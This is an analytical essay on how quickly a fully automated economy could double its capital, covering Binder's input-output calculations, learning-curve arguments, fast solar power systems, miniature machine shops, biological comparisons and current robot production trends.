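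Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development, automation and research together, and users can choose their own assumptions. It includes adjustment costs, which Hanson and the simple one-capital formula leave out. Expanding capital faster costs more in the model, and investors account for this when they decide how much to spend on new capital.

Suppose, as an invented example, that new capital costs 10% extra when yearly additions, before subtracting wear, equal 10% of the stock, 20% extra when they equal 20%, and so on. With A at 0.5 and full reinvestment, the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.4 years. With A at 5, it rises from less than two months to about five. Adjustment costs therefore matter most for the shortest estimates, and no economy has grown fast enough to show how large they would be at such speeds.

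## Estimates from input-output tables

The one-capital formula uses a single figure for output per unit of capital, which leaves out large differences between industries. A power company needs far more equipment per dollar of sales than a building firm, and neither can grow for long without the other. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* instead uses US government data on 398 industries. Binder calculates that if labour were free and plants kept their current hours, physical capital and output could grow together at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 14 months.

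On 9 May 2026, Binder revised his results using more realistic assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Like any von Neumann growth rate, the revised figures assume full reinvestment and the mix of industries that maximizes growth.

### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's question

Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. *The Persistent Statistical Structure of the US Input Output Coefficient Matrices* explains that his tables record the flows between industries in money. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining. Dividing those amounts by the value of the aluminium gives the spending on each input per dollar of aluminium produced. Companion tables show the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

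In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and Binder writes that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the method works a few years ahead for an economy similar to the one in the tables, but an economy devoted to building more machines would be much less similar.

Von Neumann asked how fast such an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes a version in which each process uses inputs and produces outputs in fixed proportions, and the only choice is how much to use each process. For any choice, the good with the lowest ratio of total output to total input limits growth. The maximum growth factor is the highest ratio that every good can reach at once, and the economy shrinks if this factor is below 1. Binder's continuous rate of 0.61 corresponds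 to a factor of 1.84 a year.

This maximum also matters for an economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, the best long-run growth path usually coincides with the fastest-growing one after an initial transition. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it is out of the way. Jinkichi Tsukui used one to study Japan in *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (1968), and Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui studied Japan again in *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (1970).

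### The balance of inputs and outputs

In an economy that consumes and exports nothing, each industry's output has three uses:

- **Intermediate inputs:** goods that other industries use up, such as the steel in a car or the electricity that melts the steel.
- **Replacement:** new equipment and buildings that take the place of worn-out ones.
- **New capital:** equipment and buildings that add to the stock.

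Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If all industries grow at the same rate g, the balance is

x = Mx + Rx + gCx.

M, R and C are tables with a row for each good and a column for each industry. Per dollar of an industry's output, M gives the amount of each good it uses up, R the amount it needs each year for replacements, and C the amount it must hold as capital. An industry growing at rate g needs its capital to grow at the same rate, so the goods needed each year for new capital are gCx.

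For most values of g, no mix of outputs satisfies the balance for every good. The maximum growth rate is the value for which a mix with positive output in every industry does. Finding it is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table of numbers multiplies a list whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Rearranging the balance gives

(I − M − R)⁻¹Cx = (1/g)x,

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables. The left side is the total output, counting the whole supply chain, that it would take to build the economy's capital stock. The largest eigenvalue is 1/g, and the list x that goes with it is the mix of industries that can sustain this growth. A standard result, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, ensures that there is only one such mix.

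An economy can grow only if it produces more than it uses up. For intermediate inputs, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) states that no group of industries can require more than it collectively produces. If capital wears out, the surplus must also be large enough to replace it.

### An economy of machines and energy

An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Its only capital is machines, and 10% of them wear out each year.

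| Per $1 of yearly output | Machine makers | Energy producers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Machine parts used up | $0.20 | None |
| Machines in use | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Machines worn out each year | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Suppose the machine makers produce $100 of machines a year and use $20 of energy to do it. The energy producers use a fifth of their own output, so they must produce $25. Each industry then has $100 of machines in use. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 are used as parts and $20 replace worn-out machines, which leaves $60 to add to the two industries' stock of $200. The economy grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in 2.3 years. The eigenvalue is 1/0.3, or 3.33.

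The economy would grow more slowly with any other mix. If it kept producing $100 of energy for every $100 of machines, $60 of the energy would have no use. The energy producers would need $400 of machines, wear would rise to $50, and the remaining $30 of machines would add only 6% a year to a stock of $500. If it produced only $15 of energy, two-fifths of the machine factories would stand idle and growth would be 20% a year.

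A small industry can have a large effect on growth. Energy is only a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix, but it uses half the machines. If energy producers needed $8 of machines per dollar of output instead of $4, growth would fall from 0.3 to 0.17 per year and the doubling time would rise to 4.2 years.

### The US data

Binder takes his recipes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. He counts 402 industries in them, and his model keeps the 398 that appear both as an industry and as a product that other industries buy.

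For capital, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the Bureau's accounts of private equipment and structures. The accounts divide the stock into about 60 types of asset, which Binder matches to the industries that make them. For instance, a warehouse counts as output of the construction industry and a lathe as that of machinery makers. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures 2–4%, so an electronics factory needs replacements much sooner than a power network.

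The private accounts leave out public infrastructure that industry depends on. Binder adds $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power plants and networks, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. He assigns the roads to industries according to how much transport they buy, so an industry that doubles must also double the roads assigned to it.

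How fast this capital can reproduce depends on how fully it runs. Binder uses four levels of utilisation:

- **Current:** plants run as they do now.
- **Full production:** plants keep their existing shifts but have no idle machines.
- **Emergency:** plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.
- **168 hours a week:** plants never stop, which is a theoretical limit.

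The first three levels come from a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers, supplemented by other data for mining, utilities and construction. Running longer hours would help some industries much more than others. Construction works about 40 hours a week, so its equipment could do 4.2 times as much work if it never stopped. Utilities already run for about 140 hours a week, so they could gain only a fifth.

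With free labour, the growth rate rises from 0.61 a year at current utilisation to 0.77 at full production, 0.85 at emergency utilisation and 1.38 at 168 hours a week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rates. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still need time to cool.

The rate of 0.61 is well above the figure from Forethought's factory method, which gives about 0.38 for US manufacturing after 10% depreciation. This is surprising because Binder's figure also covers power stations, mines and roads, which should slow growth. Construction probably explains part of the difference, since a fast-growing economy would need a lot of it and construction firms need little equipment of their own. They owned $458 billion of fixed assets in 2022, less than 2% of the private capital in Binder's data, yet the industry accounts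 for 4.7% of current output.

### The cost of robots and computing

Real automation would replace workers with capital, so Binder adds two industries to the 398, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Replacing a physical worker takes a robot body and computing, while replacing an office worker takes only computing. Binder counts all production and nonsupervisory staff as physical workers, which probably overstates the number of bodies needed, because in many industries these staff include clerks.

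His central estimate for a robot body is $30,000. He says humanoids now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but manufacturers make few of them and do much of the engineering by hand. A humanoid needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and Tesla is aiming for an eventual price below $20,000. A robot working almost without a break would do the work of about four full-time people. At $30 an hour, that work would be worth about $260,000 a year, and the body would pay for itself in six weeks.

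The computing estimate is less certain. It relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the human brain plausibly takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A server with eight AI chips can do 30 times as many. It can also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while people work about 2,000, so one server could replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder puts the payback time at about a week. At his figure of $70,000 a year, 130 workers cost $9.1 million, which implies 17 days, though the difference hardly matters for growth.

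On these figures, replacing a physical worker takes about $7,500 of robot body and $3,300 of computing equipment, compared with $70,000 a year in labour costs. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the running cost of robots and computing at roughly 8% of the human wage.

The table shows the continuous annual growth rate, with the doubling time of the whole automated economy in brackets. These figures apply if all output goes into new capital and construction takes no time.

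| Utilisation | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full production | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

At the central estimates, robots and computing add only about a month to the doubling time. Raising their cost tenfold cuts the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 in Binder's revised results, a fall of about 40%, though his essay says that even a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". The economy would still double in a year and a half, so his broader conclusion holds.

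The tenfold case is a useful test for robot bodies because it assumes a price of $300,000, which is close to today's. It is a weaker test for computing because Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If Binder's central figure is near the middle of that range, the top would be about a hundred times that figure.

### What the fastest-growing economy would produce

The fastest-growing mix of output would contain much more construction, machinery and metal than today's economy. The shares below use current prices and the central cost estimates for robots and computing.

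| Industry | Share of current output | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot bodies | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing industries in the table would grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change as the economy changed. Still, the calculation depends most on data for industries that are now small. Machinery makers' share would be about 16 times today's, so an error in the data on their inputs or capital needs would matter far more than the same error for retailers or hospitals.

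Robots make up only a small share of output because each one is cheap compared with the work it does. Robots and data centres together make up about 2%. If both cost ten times as much, their share would approach 20% before the rest of the economy adjusted. Other industries would still need their materials and replacements, so most of the extra cost would reduce the output left for new capital. This is probably why growth slows so much in the tenfold case.

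### Other rich countries

To check whether the US is unusual, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data on 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (1.0 year). The mean is 0.54 (1.3 years), the same as the US rate.

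Binder excludes Ireland, with a rate of 1.14, because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes output look large compared with the factories in the country. He excludes the United Kingdom, at 0.92, because of a problem with its capital data. Including both would raise the mean to 0.60.

The comparison is good evidence that the result does not depend on some peculiarity of US industry, but the method is almost the same for every country, so a flaw in it would affect them all. The estimates are also sensitive to the capital data. A problem in the British data produced a rate 70% above the mean. Binder noticed the problem because the rate stood out, and a smaller error would be harder to spot.

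The check doesn't cover poorer countries, for which Binder couldn't find detailed enough tables. He thinks their rates might be higher because they use more labour and less capital.

### Assumptions that make the estimate too low

Fixed recipes are the most important of these. Firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive, so they use a lot of machinery to save labour, and they pay for offices and services that robots would not need. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machines. If robot labour were cheap, some older and simpler methods would become attractive again. Binder estimates that adapting production to cheap labour would raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year.

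The estimate of depreciation is probably too high as well. The official figures include the value equipment loses when better equipment becomes available. In a model with no new technology, nothing would become obsolete, so the economy would need fewer replacements.

The model also leaves out trade. This is correct for the world as a whole, which has no outside trading partners, but it probably understates growth for the US alone, which could import machinery while its own factories expanded. The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because Binder assumes that the goods the US now imports would need the same inputs as goods made in the US.

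### Assumptions that could push the estimate either way

Binder has capital data for only about 70 groups of industries. He gives every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output, so machine tool makers get the same ratio as farm machinery makers. The estimate is too high if the industries that matter most for growth need more capital than the rest of their group, and too low if they need less.

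Versions of the model with fewer industries give somewhat lower rates. With free labour and current utilisation, the US rate is 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. The 71-industry figure comes from the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder concludes that more detailed tables would probably raise the rates for other countries too. However, the versions with 71 and 398 industries use essentially the same capital ratios, so the difference between them shows the effect of more detailed recipes but not of more detailed capital data.

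Using dollars instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours usually causes little error. If the price of energy doubled in the two-industry economy, machine makers would spend $0.40 on energy per dollar of output, but energy producers would need only $2 of machines per dollar of output, and the growth rate would still be 0.3. Dollars are misleading when one industry sells very different goods. For example, the 2017 tables combine iron mining with gold and silver mining, so a steel mill in the model buys a mixture of the three. This mixture probably has little effect, since mining is only about 1% of output.

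The calculation may also contain mistakes. Binder used the AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in all aspects of the project. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain the equations, data sources and OECD comparison, with heavy AI assistance, and that they are less polished than the main text. The equations follow the standard form, so errors are more likely in the hundreds of choices needed to match assets with industries. There is no obvious reason why such errors would make growth look faster rather than slower.

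### Assumptions that make the estimate too high

The capital accounts record what equipment is worth after wear, not what it would cost new. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still make as many parts as a new one. A new factory would then cost more per unit of output than the accounts suggest. If new machines in the two-industry economy cost 50% more than the accounts showed, and spending on replacements stayed the same, growth would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The accounts of equipment and structures also leave out stocks of materials and unfinished goods, which would have to grow with everything else.

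The results in the table don't account for worse ore, more expensive energy or construction delays. Binder's allowances for these lower the central rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.59, and any consumption lowers it further.

Binder also assumes that robots work as well as the people they replace. If they didn't, raising the assumed cost of robots would capture only part of the effect. A robot that worked at half speed would cost twice as much per job, which is well within the tenfold case. But it would also keep the machines around it busy for twice as long, so a factory of such robots would make half as much with the same equipment. Construction is especially exposed to this problem. It makes up a fifth of the fastest-growing mix, and it needs little capital today because people do so much of the work.

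The one-capital formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 8% of capital wore out each year and every industry needed twice as much capital per unit of output, the central rate at current utilisation would fall from 0.56 to 0.24, and the doubling time would rise from 15 months to 2.9 years. The economy would take ten years to double only if it needed more than four times as much capital per unit of output as Binder assumes. The known problems with the data seem far too small to raise capital needs that much, but robots that worked much more slowly than people could do so.

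Introducing a repost of the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, since the calculation assumes full automation and high reinvestment from the start.

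## The case for doubling times of months, weeks or days

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes the production methods of 2017, which Binder calls a poor fit for a robot economy. Faster estimates assume different methods or costs that fall with experience, or are derived from physical limits on how fast a system can copy itself. The doubling times in the table are calculations, except those for living organisms, which have been observed.

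| Basis of the estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods chosen for cheap labour | All physical capital | 4–8 months | The methods, in plants run by people |
| Learning curves | Robots | Falls from a year to weeks or less | Past cost declines in other products |
| Very light solar power systems | Electricity supply | About two weeks | Some components, partly in laboratories |
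| Miniature machine shops | Small steel machines with imported electronics | Five weeks | Full-size machine shops |
| Biology | Fruit flies and rats | Days for flies, six weeks for rats | The animals |

### Methods chosen for cheap labour

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast an automated economy could grow if firms chose methods suited to cheap robots, using only present or past technology. He assumes full reinvestment and plants that run around the clock. With 2017 methods and quick construction, the growth rate is 0.68 a year and capital doubles in 12 months. He then makes four changes.

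Of his changes, Binder is most confident about removing whatever serves only human workers. A mining company buys lunches, rents offices and runs a payroll department, and an automated mine would need none of these. Binder removes office buildings entirely and takes 10% off the cost of items such as vehicles, which would no longer need driver's cabs. This raises growth to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months.

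Running every factory as well as the best ones adds only a little. The top tenth of US factories produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, but Binder attributes only about a third of the variation between factories to things AI could fix, such as management and training. He also assumes that half of the gain would save labour, which would already be cheap. The resulting effect is much smaller than the factor of two to four in Forethought's factory method. Binder's figure is more convincing because it separates labour savings from equipment savings.

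Firms would also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose a shed costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $60 and lasts five. At an interest rate of 5%, the solid shed costs $6.50 a year over its life and the flimsy one $13.90. If capital can double every year, money tied up in a shed could have earned 100% a year elsewhere. At that interest rate, the solid shed costs $100 a year and the flimsy one $62. It is uncertain how far designers could cut costs by shortening equipment's life. Binder's more ambitious case uses limits that the AI model Claude estimated for each type of equipment, not limits based on measurements.

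The last change is to use more labour and less machinery for the same job. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and Binder applies their results to a fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour. He warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously. With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with Claude's limits, and capital doubles in about six months.

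### Why the potential growth rate has fallen since 1947

Older production methods offer a check on these calculations because people actually used them. The free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machinery. Two hypothetical plants, each producing $10 million a year after material and energy costs, show why this replacement lowers the rate.

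| | Older plant | Newer plant |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | $8 million | $20 million |
| Workers | 50 | 5 |
| Yearly cost of machinery and workers, at $70,000 each | $4.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Yearly cost with robots at 8% of the wage | $1.1 million | $2.0 million |
| Doubling time of capital with free labour, before wear | 7 months | 17 months |

The costs include interest and wear, assumed to total 10% of the machinery's value each year. The newer plant is cheaper at human wages, so firms were right to build it, but with cheap robots the older plant costs less and reproduces its own value much faster.

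Binder's model chooses among US production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It has this choice in only 97 of the 398 industries, because most products have changed too much to compare. Each method must come with its whole set of inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. The model uses the oldest methods for many heavy industrial goods and 1987 methods for most machinery. If the choice is limited to goods that Binder can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and no offices are needed, growth is 1.12 a year and capital doubles in about seven months. With all 97 industries, better management and short-lived equipment, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year and capital doubles in under five months.

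This range of four to eight months has the best support of the fast estimates, since factories have used most of the methods at scale. But those factories had human workers, and the old methods needed little machinery because skilled people did so much by hand. Robots would have to match those people in speed as well as cost. The data are also weaker for the early years, and for 1947 Binder had to use the mix of equipment and buildings from 1963. A fast-growing economy that uses labour-intensive methods today would be a useful comparison. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he would expect China's rate to be somewhat higher than the US rate, but he could not find reliable Chinese data.

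Fuel is a bigger problem. The fourth part of the series compares an economy without offices that burns today's fuels with one that runs on electricity from today's solar panels. Ignoring construction delays, the fuel-burning economy grows at 1.15 a year and doubles in seven months. The solar economy grows at 0.48 and doubles in 17 months, because solar farms need so much equipment. Binder also says that, at today's costs, an economy that didn't burn fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader objected that four hours of batteries would be far too little to make solar power reliable, and adding storage could slow growth further. A doubling time of four to eight months therefore requires either a great deal of fossil fuel or much cheaper clean energy.

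### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

The calculations so far leave technology unchanged. Forethought argues that robots would become cheaper as factories made more of them, so growth would accelerate. The argument uses learning curves, which measure how much unit cost falls each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If robots cost half as much, the same spending buys twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

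That range comes from studies of other products. In these, production had to double one to ten times to halve the cost of chemicals, and one to two and a half times to halve the cost of computer hardware. The figure for the whole economy was three doublings, but that study counted doublings of research spending instead of units produced. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

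The table shows one path, calculated by hand. The number of robots takes one year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles each time the number has doubled three times.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time elapsed | Robots compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.3 years | 512 times |
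| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |
| 13–15 | 3 weeks | 5.8 years | 33,000 times |
| 16–18 | 11 days | 5.9 years | 262,000 times |

On this path the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. If each halving of cost takes one doubling, it becomes infinite after two years, and if each takes five, after ten. Something must stop the acceleration before then, but the learning curve doesn't show what will stop it or when.

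There are three reasons to doubt that a fall in robot prices would speed up the growth of physical capital this much. The first is that robots are a small part of the capital stock, so even if robots and computing were free, Binder's original growth rate would barely rise. It would double only if steel mills, machine tools and power stations also halved in cost. Forethought acknowledges that this is a major uncertainty and says that any type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest if nothing could replace it.

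Mature industries would also learn slowly at first, because they have already produced so much. An industry that has grown 3% a year for a long time has already produced about 33 times its current yearly output. Even if its output then doubled every year, the first doubling of its cumulative production would take 4.6 years, and by then its yearly output would have grown 24-fold. Very few humanoid robots have been built, so their costs could fall much sooner.

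Finally, products can get cheaper without capital reproducing itself faster. US manufacturers have cut the cost of many goods since 1947 while the economy's potential growth rate fell, because much of the saving was in labour. After automation, engineers would have good reason to save capital instead, so learning might do more for growth than it did in the past, though past learning curves can't show how much more.

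Forethought also estimates how fast robots could double before energy limits their growth. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. If robots used as much power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that if the cost of robots halved with every three doublings in their number, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours. If each halving took five doublings, it would fall to a few days, and if each took one, to less than a second.

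The last result is physically absurd, which is a reason to distrust the method over such a long range. The billionfold increase is also possible only because humanoids are so rare today. Forethought thinks world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the whole capital stock grew by that much, with energy use in proportion, its doubling time would fall to between two and a half and five weeks at three doublings per halving of cost, or to between two and three months at five. Even on Forethought's own learning curves, the middle of the range is weeks rather than hours.

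### How fast an energy system can repay its energy

Learning cannot push growth past certain physical limits, and the energy limit may be the easiest to calculate. The energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, compounded continuously, so it needs at least seven days to double even if nothing else limits its growth. Today's silicon panels have a payback time of about a year, which would make the shortest possible doubling time about eight months.

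In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a solar power system to generate the energy used to make it as quickly as possible. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors, but a fast-growing economy could use panels that last a year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that capture sunlight even when extremely thin. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so the panel alone generates that energy in 28 hours. Including cables, power converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises the time to 10.4 days.

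The factories that make the system take energy to build too, and they matter more when growth is fast. A factory's energy cost is spread over everything it has made, and in a rapidly growing economy most factories are new and have made little. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's payback time T in days is

T = 10.4 + 154g.

At the fastest possible growth, the growth rate g equals 1/T, where T is the payback time. Solving the two equations gives a payback time of 18.7 days and a growth rate of 0.054 a day, so the electricity supply doubles in 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Without those delays, but with factories that need as much capital as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days.

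Nobody has built such a system. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached an efficiency of 28% in laboratories. Binder assumes 25% for a whole panel, which is the top of the range he expects after manufacturing losses. One battery catalyst has to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate the factories' size. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above current world power use. Seawater could supply more iodine, though, and other designs might avoid caesium.

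These problems could make the doubling time several times longer, and it would still be only a few months. But the calculation covers only electricity. When Binder sets the cost of energy to zero in his model of today's economy, growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit it. He thinks robots and chips could hold back growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains, and he finds their limits harder to work out from first principles. His electricity calculation is good evidence that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year, but it doesn't show that the whole economy could double in weeks.

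### Smaller machines

Smaller machines might work faster. A cutting tool moving at the same speed finishes a part one-fifth the size in one-fifth of the time, because it travels one-fifth as far. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the idea to a 1959 speech in which the physicist Richard Feynman proposed machine shops that would build ever smaller machine shops.

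Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a present-day version, a metal box one metre on each side and weighing about 50 kilograms, in which an AI-controlled robot works with a miniature lathe, a milling machine and other tools. Feynman explained in a reply to a reader that he had scaled down an ordinary 6,250-kilogram machine shop to one-fifth of its length, width and height.

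He estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a full-size shop. He assumes that the price of the machines, apart from the steel, is all labour, and one professional machinist agreed with the figure. The smaller scale makes the work five times faster, and working day and night makes it four times faster again. He then doubles the time because the robot is clumsier than a person. The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

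The doubling time in Carl Feynman's plan is for small steel machines, with the rest of the economy supplying the difficult parts. Each copy starts as a 60-kilogram package of castings, electronics and other components. Even after the machines had built their own steel mill and power supply, each new one would need a one-kilogram pack that includes its chips, so the planned billion machines would need about a billion packs. One reader objected that these parts take a large share of the effort despite being a small share of the weight. If the factories that make the chips doubled only once a year, the number of machines would eventually double at the same rate.

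Some equipment also doesn't shrink well. Carl Feynman notes that motors and ovens become relatively larger as the machinery around them shrinks, and that a steel mill has a minimum size because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Small boxes could build larger ones in stages, but larger machines work more slowly, and an economy still needs full-size ships and transformers.

Engineers have built little that tests the idea. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)* says that nobody has attempted the path Richard Feynman proposed. The nearest thing to self-reproducing robots is a factory where robots make robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1981 for $38 million. It ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three but still employed about 100 supervisors. Fanuc expected its yearly output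 to grow from $70 million to $300 million in five years, doubling every 2.4 years. That is far slower than doubling every five weeks, but it was a business plan for a single factory, so it is weak evidence about the fastest possible growth.

### What organisms show

Living things are the only systems that already copy themselves in days, so Forethought uses them to estimate how fast an industrial explosion might eventually become. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains because they think bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29°C and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, their more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks in good conditions.

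These animals show that physics allows a complicated object with senses and a brain to be copied within days. But a fly grows by eating sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, much as output of a new product can grow quickly by drawing on the rest of the economy. Algae are a fairer comparison because they grow from sunlight, water, air and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. However, Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances.

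An industrial system would have to do all this and also make steel and chips. Organisms have never needed furnaces, and most of the machinery in a chip factory has no counterpart in a cell. Davidson and Hadshar suggest two ways around the problem. Replicators might multiply first and then switch, by something like instinct, to building more complicated machines, or they might take instructions from an AI. They concede that a fruit fly can't take such instructions, since nobody can program its brain like a computer.

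A reader of their note suggested growing huge numbers of fly-like creatures that would merge, through a kind of metamorphosis, into large biological robots and build ordinary factories. Nobody has made anything similar. Even if it worked, it would mainly supply cheap labour, which Binder already assumes in the calculations. The factories, mines and power stations would still take just as long to reproduce, unless biology could replace them too.

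Do the Math's *How Much for One Protein?* (2025) objects more broadly that human devices cannot copy, heal or feed themselves, and that even the simplest life is far too complex for people to create. This fairly describes current technology and is a good reason not to expect machines that can do these things soon after full automation. It doesn't show that much more capable AI could never design them.

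People also disagree about whether the biological comparison gives an upper or a lower bound on the speed of doubling. Forethought treats days or weeks as an upper bound. A reader replied that it should be a lower bound, because evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's speed sets no limit for vehicles. Davidson and Hadshar themselves make a similar point about strength and dexterity, where they would be surprised if evolution had reached the physical limits.

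The reader is right about machines that do only what a fly does, since flies show that doubling at least that fast is possible. But a whole industrial economy could double faster than flies do, through better design, or much more slowly, because it must make steel, chips and power lines.

Binder's energy calculation is a better guide because it covers some of the work an economy must do. It applies even to nanotechnology, the last of Forethought's three stages, for which Forethought's podcast discusses doubling times of a week. Binder argues that if very small machines stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need batteries and conductors, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days. Neither figure includes the time the machines would need to make everything else.

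## Robot production when people run the factories

The estimates so far describe economies in which machines already do all the work. In their report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière start instead from today's supply chains, with ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers running everything. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, which would create almost unlimited demand, and estimate how fast manufacturers could make the robots. They mostly set aside robots that help build other robots, and they don't model what very capable AI could add. Their doubling times are for the yearly production of particular kinds of robot, not for the capital stock.

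### Production trends for five kinds of robot

The table gives their estimates of production in 2025 and of its doubling time on the trend since 2022.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
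| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative because the demand from researchers and marketers is unusual, and because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, more than 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

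Their projections for the larger categories don't match the doubling times in the table. They project 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots a year by 2031, but those doubling times would give about 73 million and 108 million.

The eight-year figure for robotic arms depends heavily on the years chosen. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier but 2% below the 2022 record, according to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*. They installed nearly 603,000 in 2025, according to Taralej. Installations therefore grew by an average of only 3% a year from 2022 to 2025, a rate that would double them in 24 years. At the 11% growth rate of 2025, they would double in under seven. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies a doubling time of nearly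 ten years.

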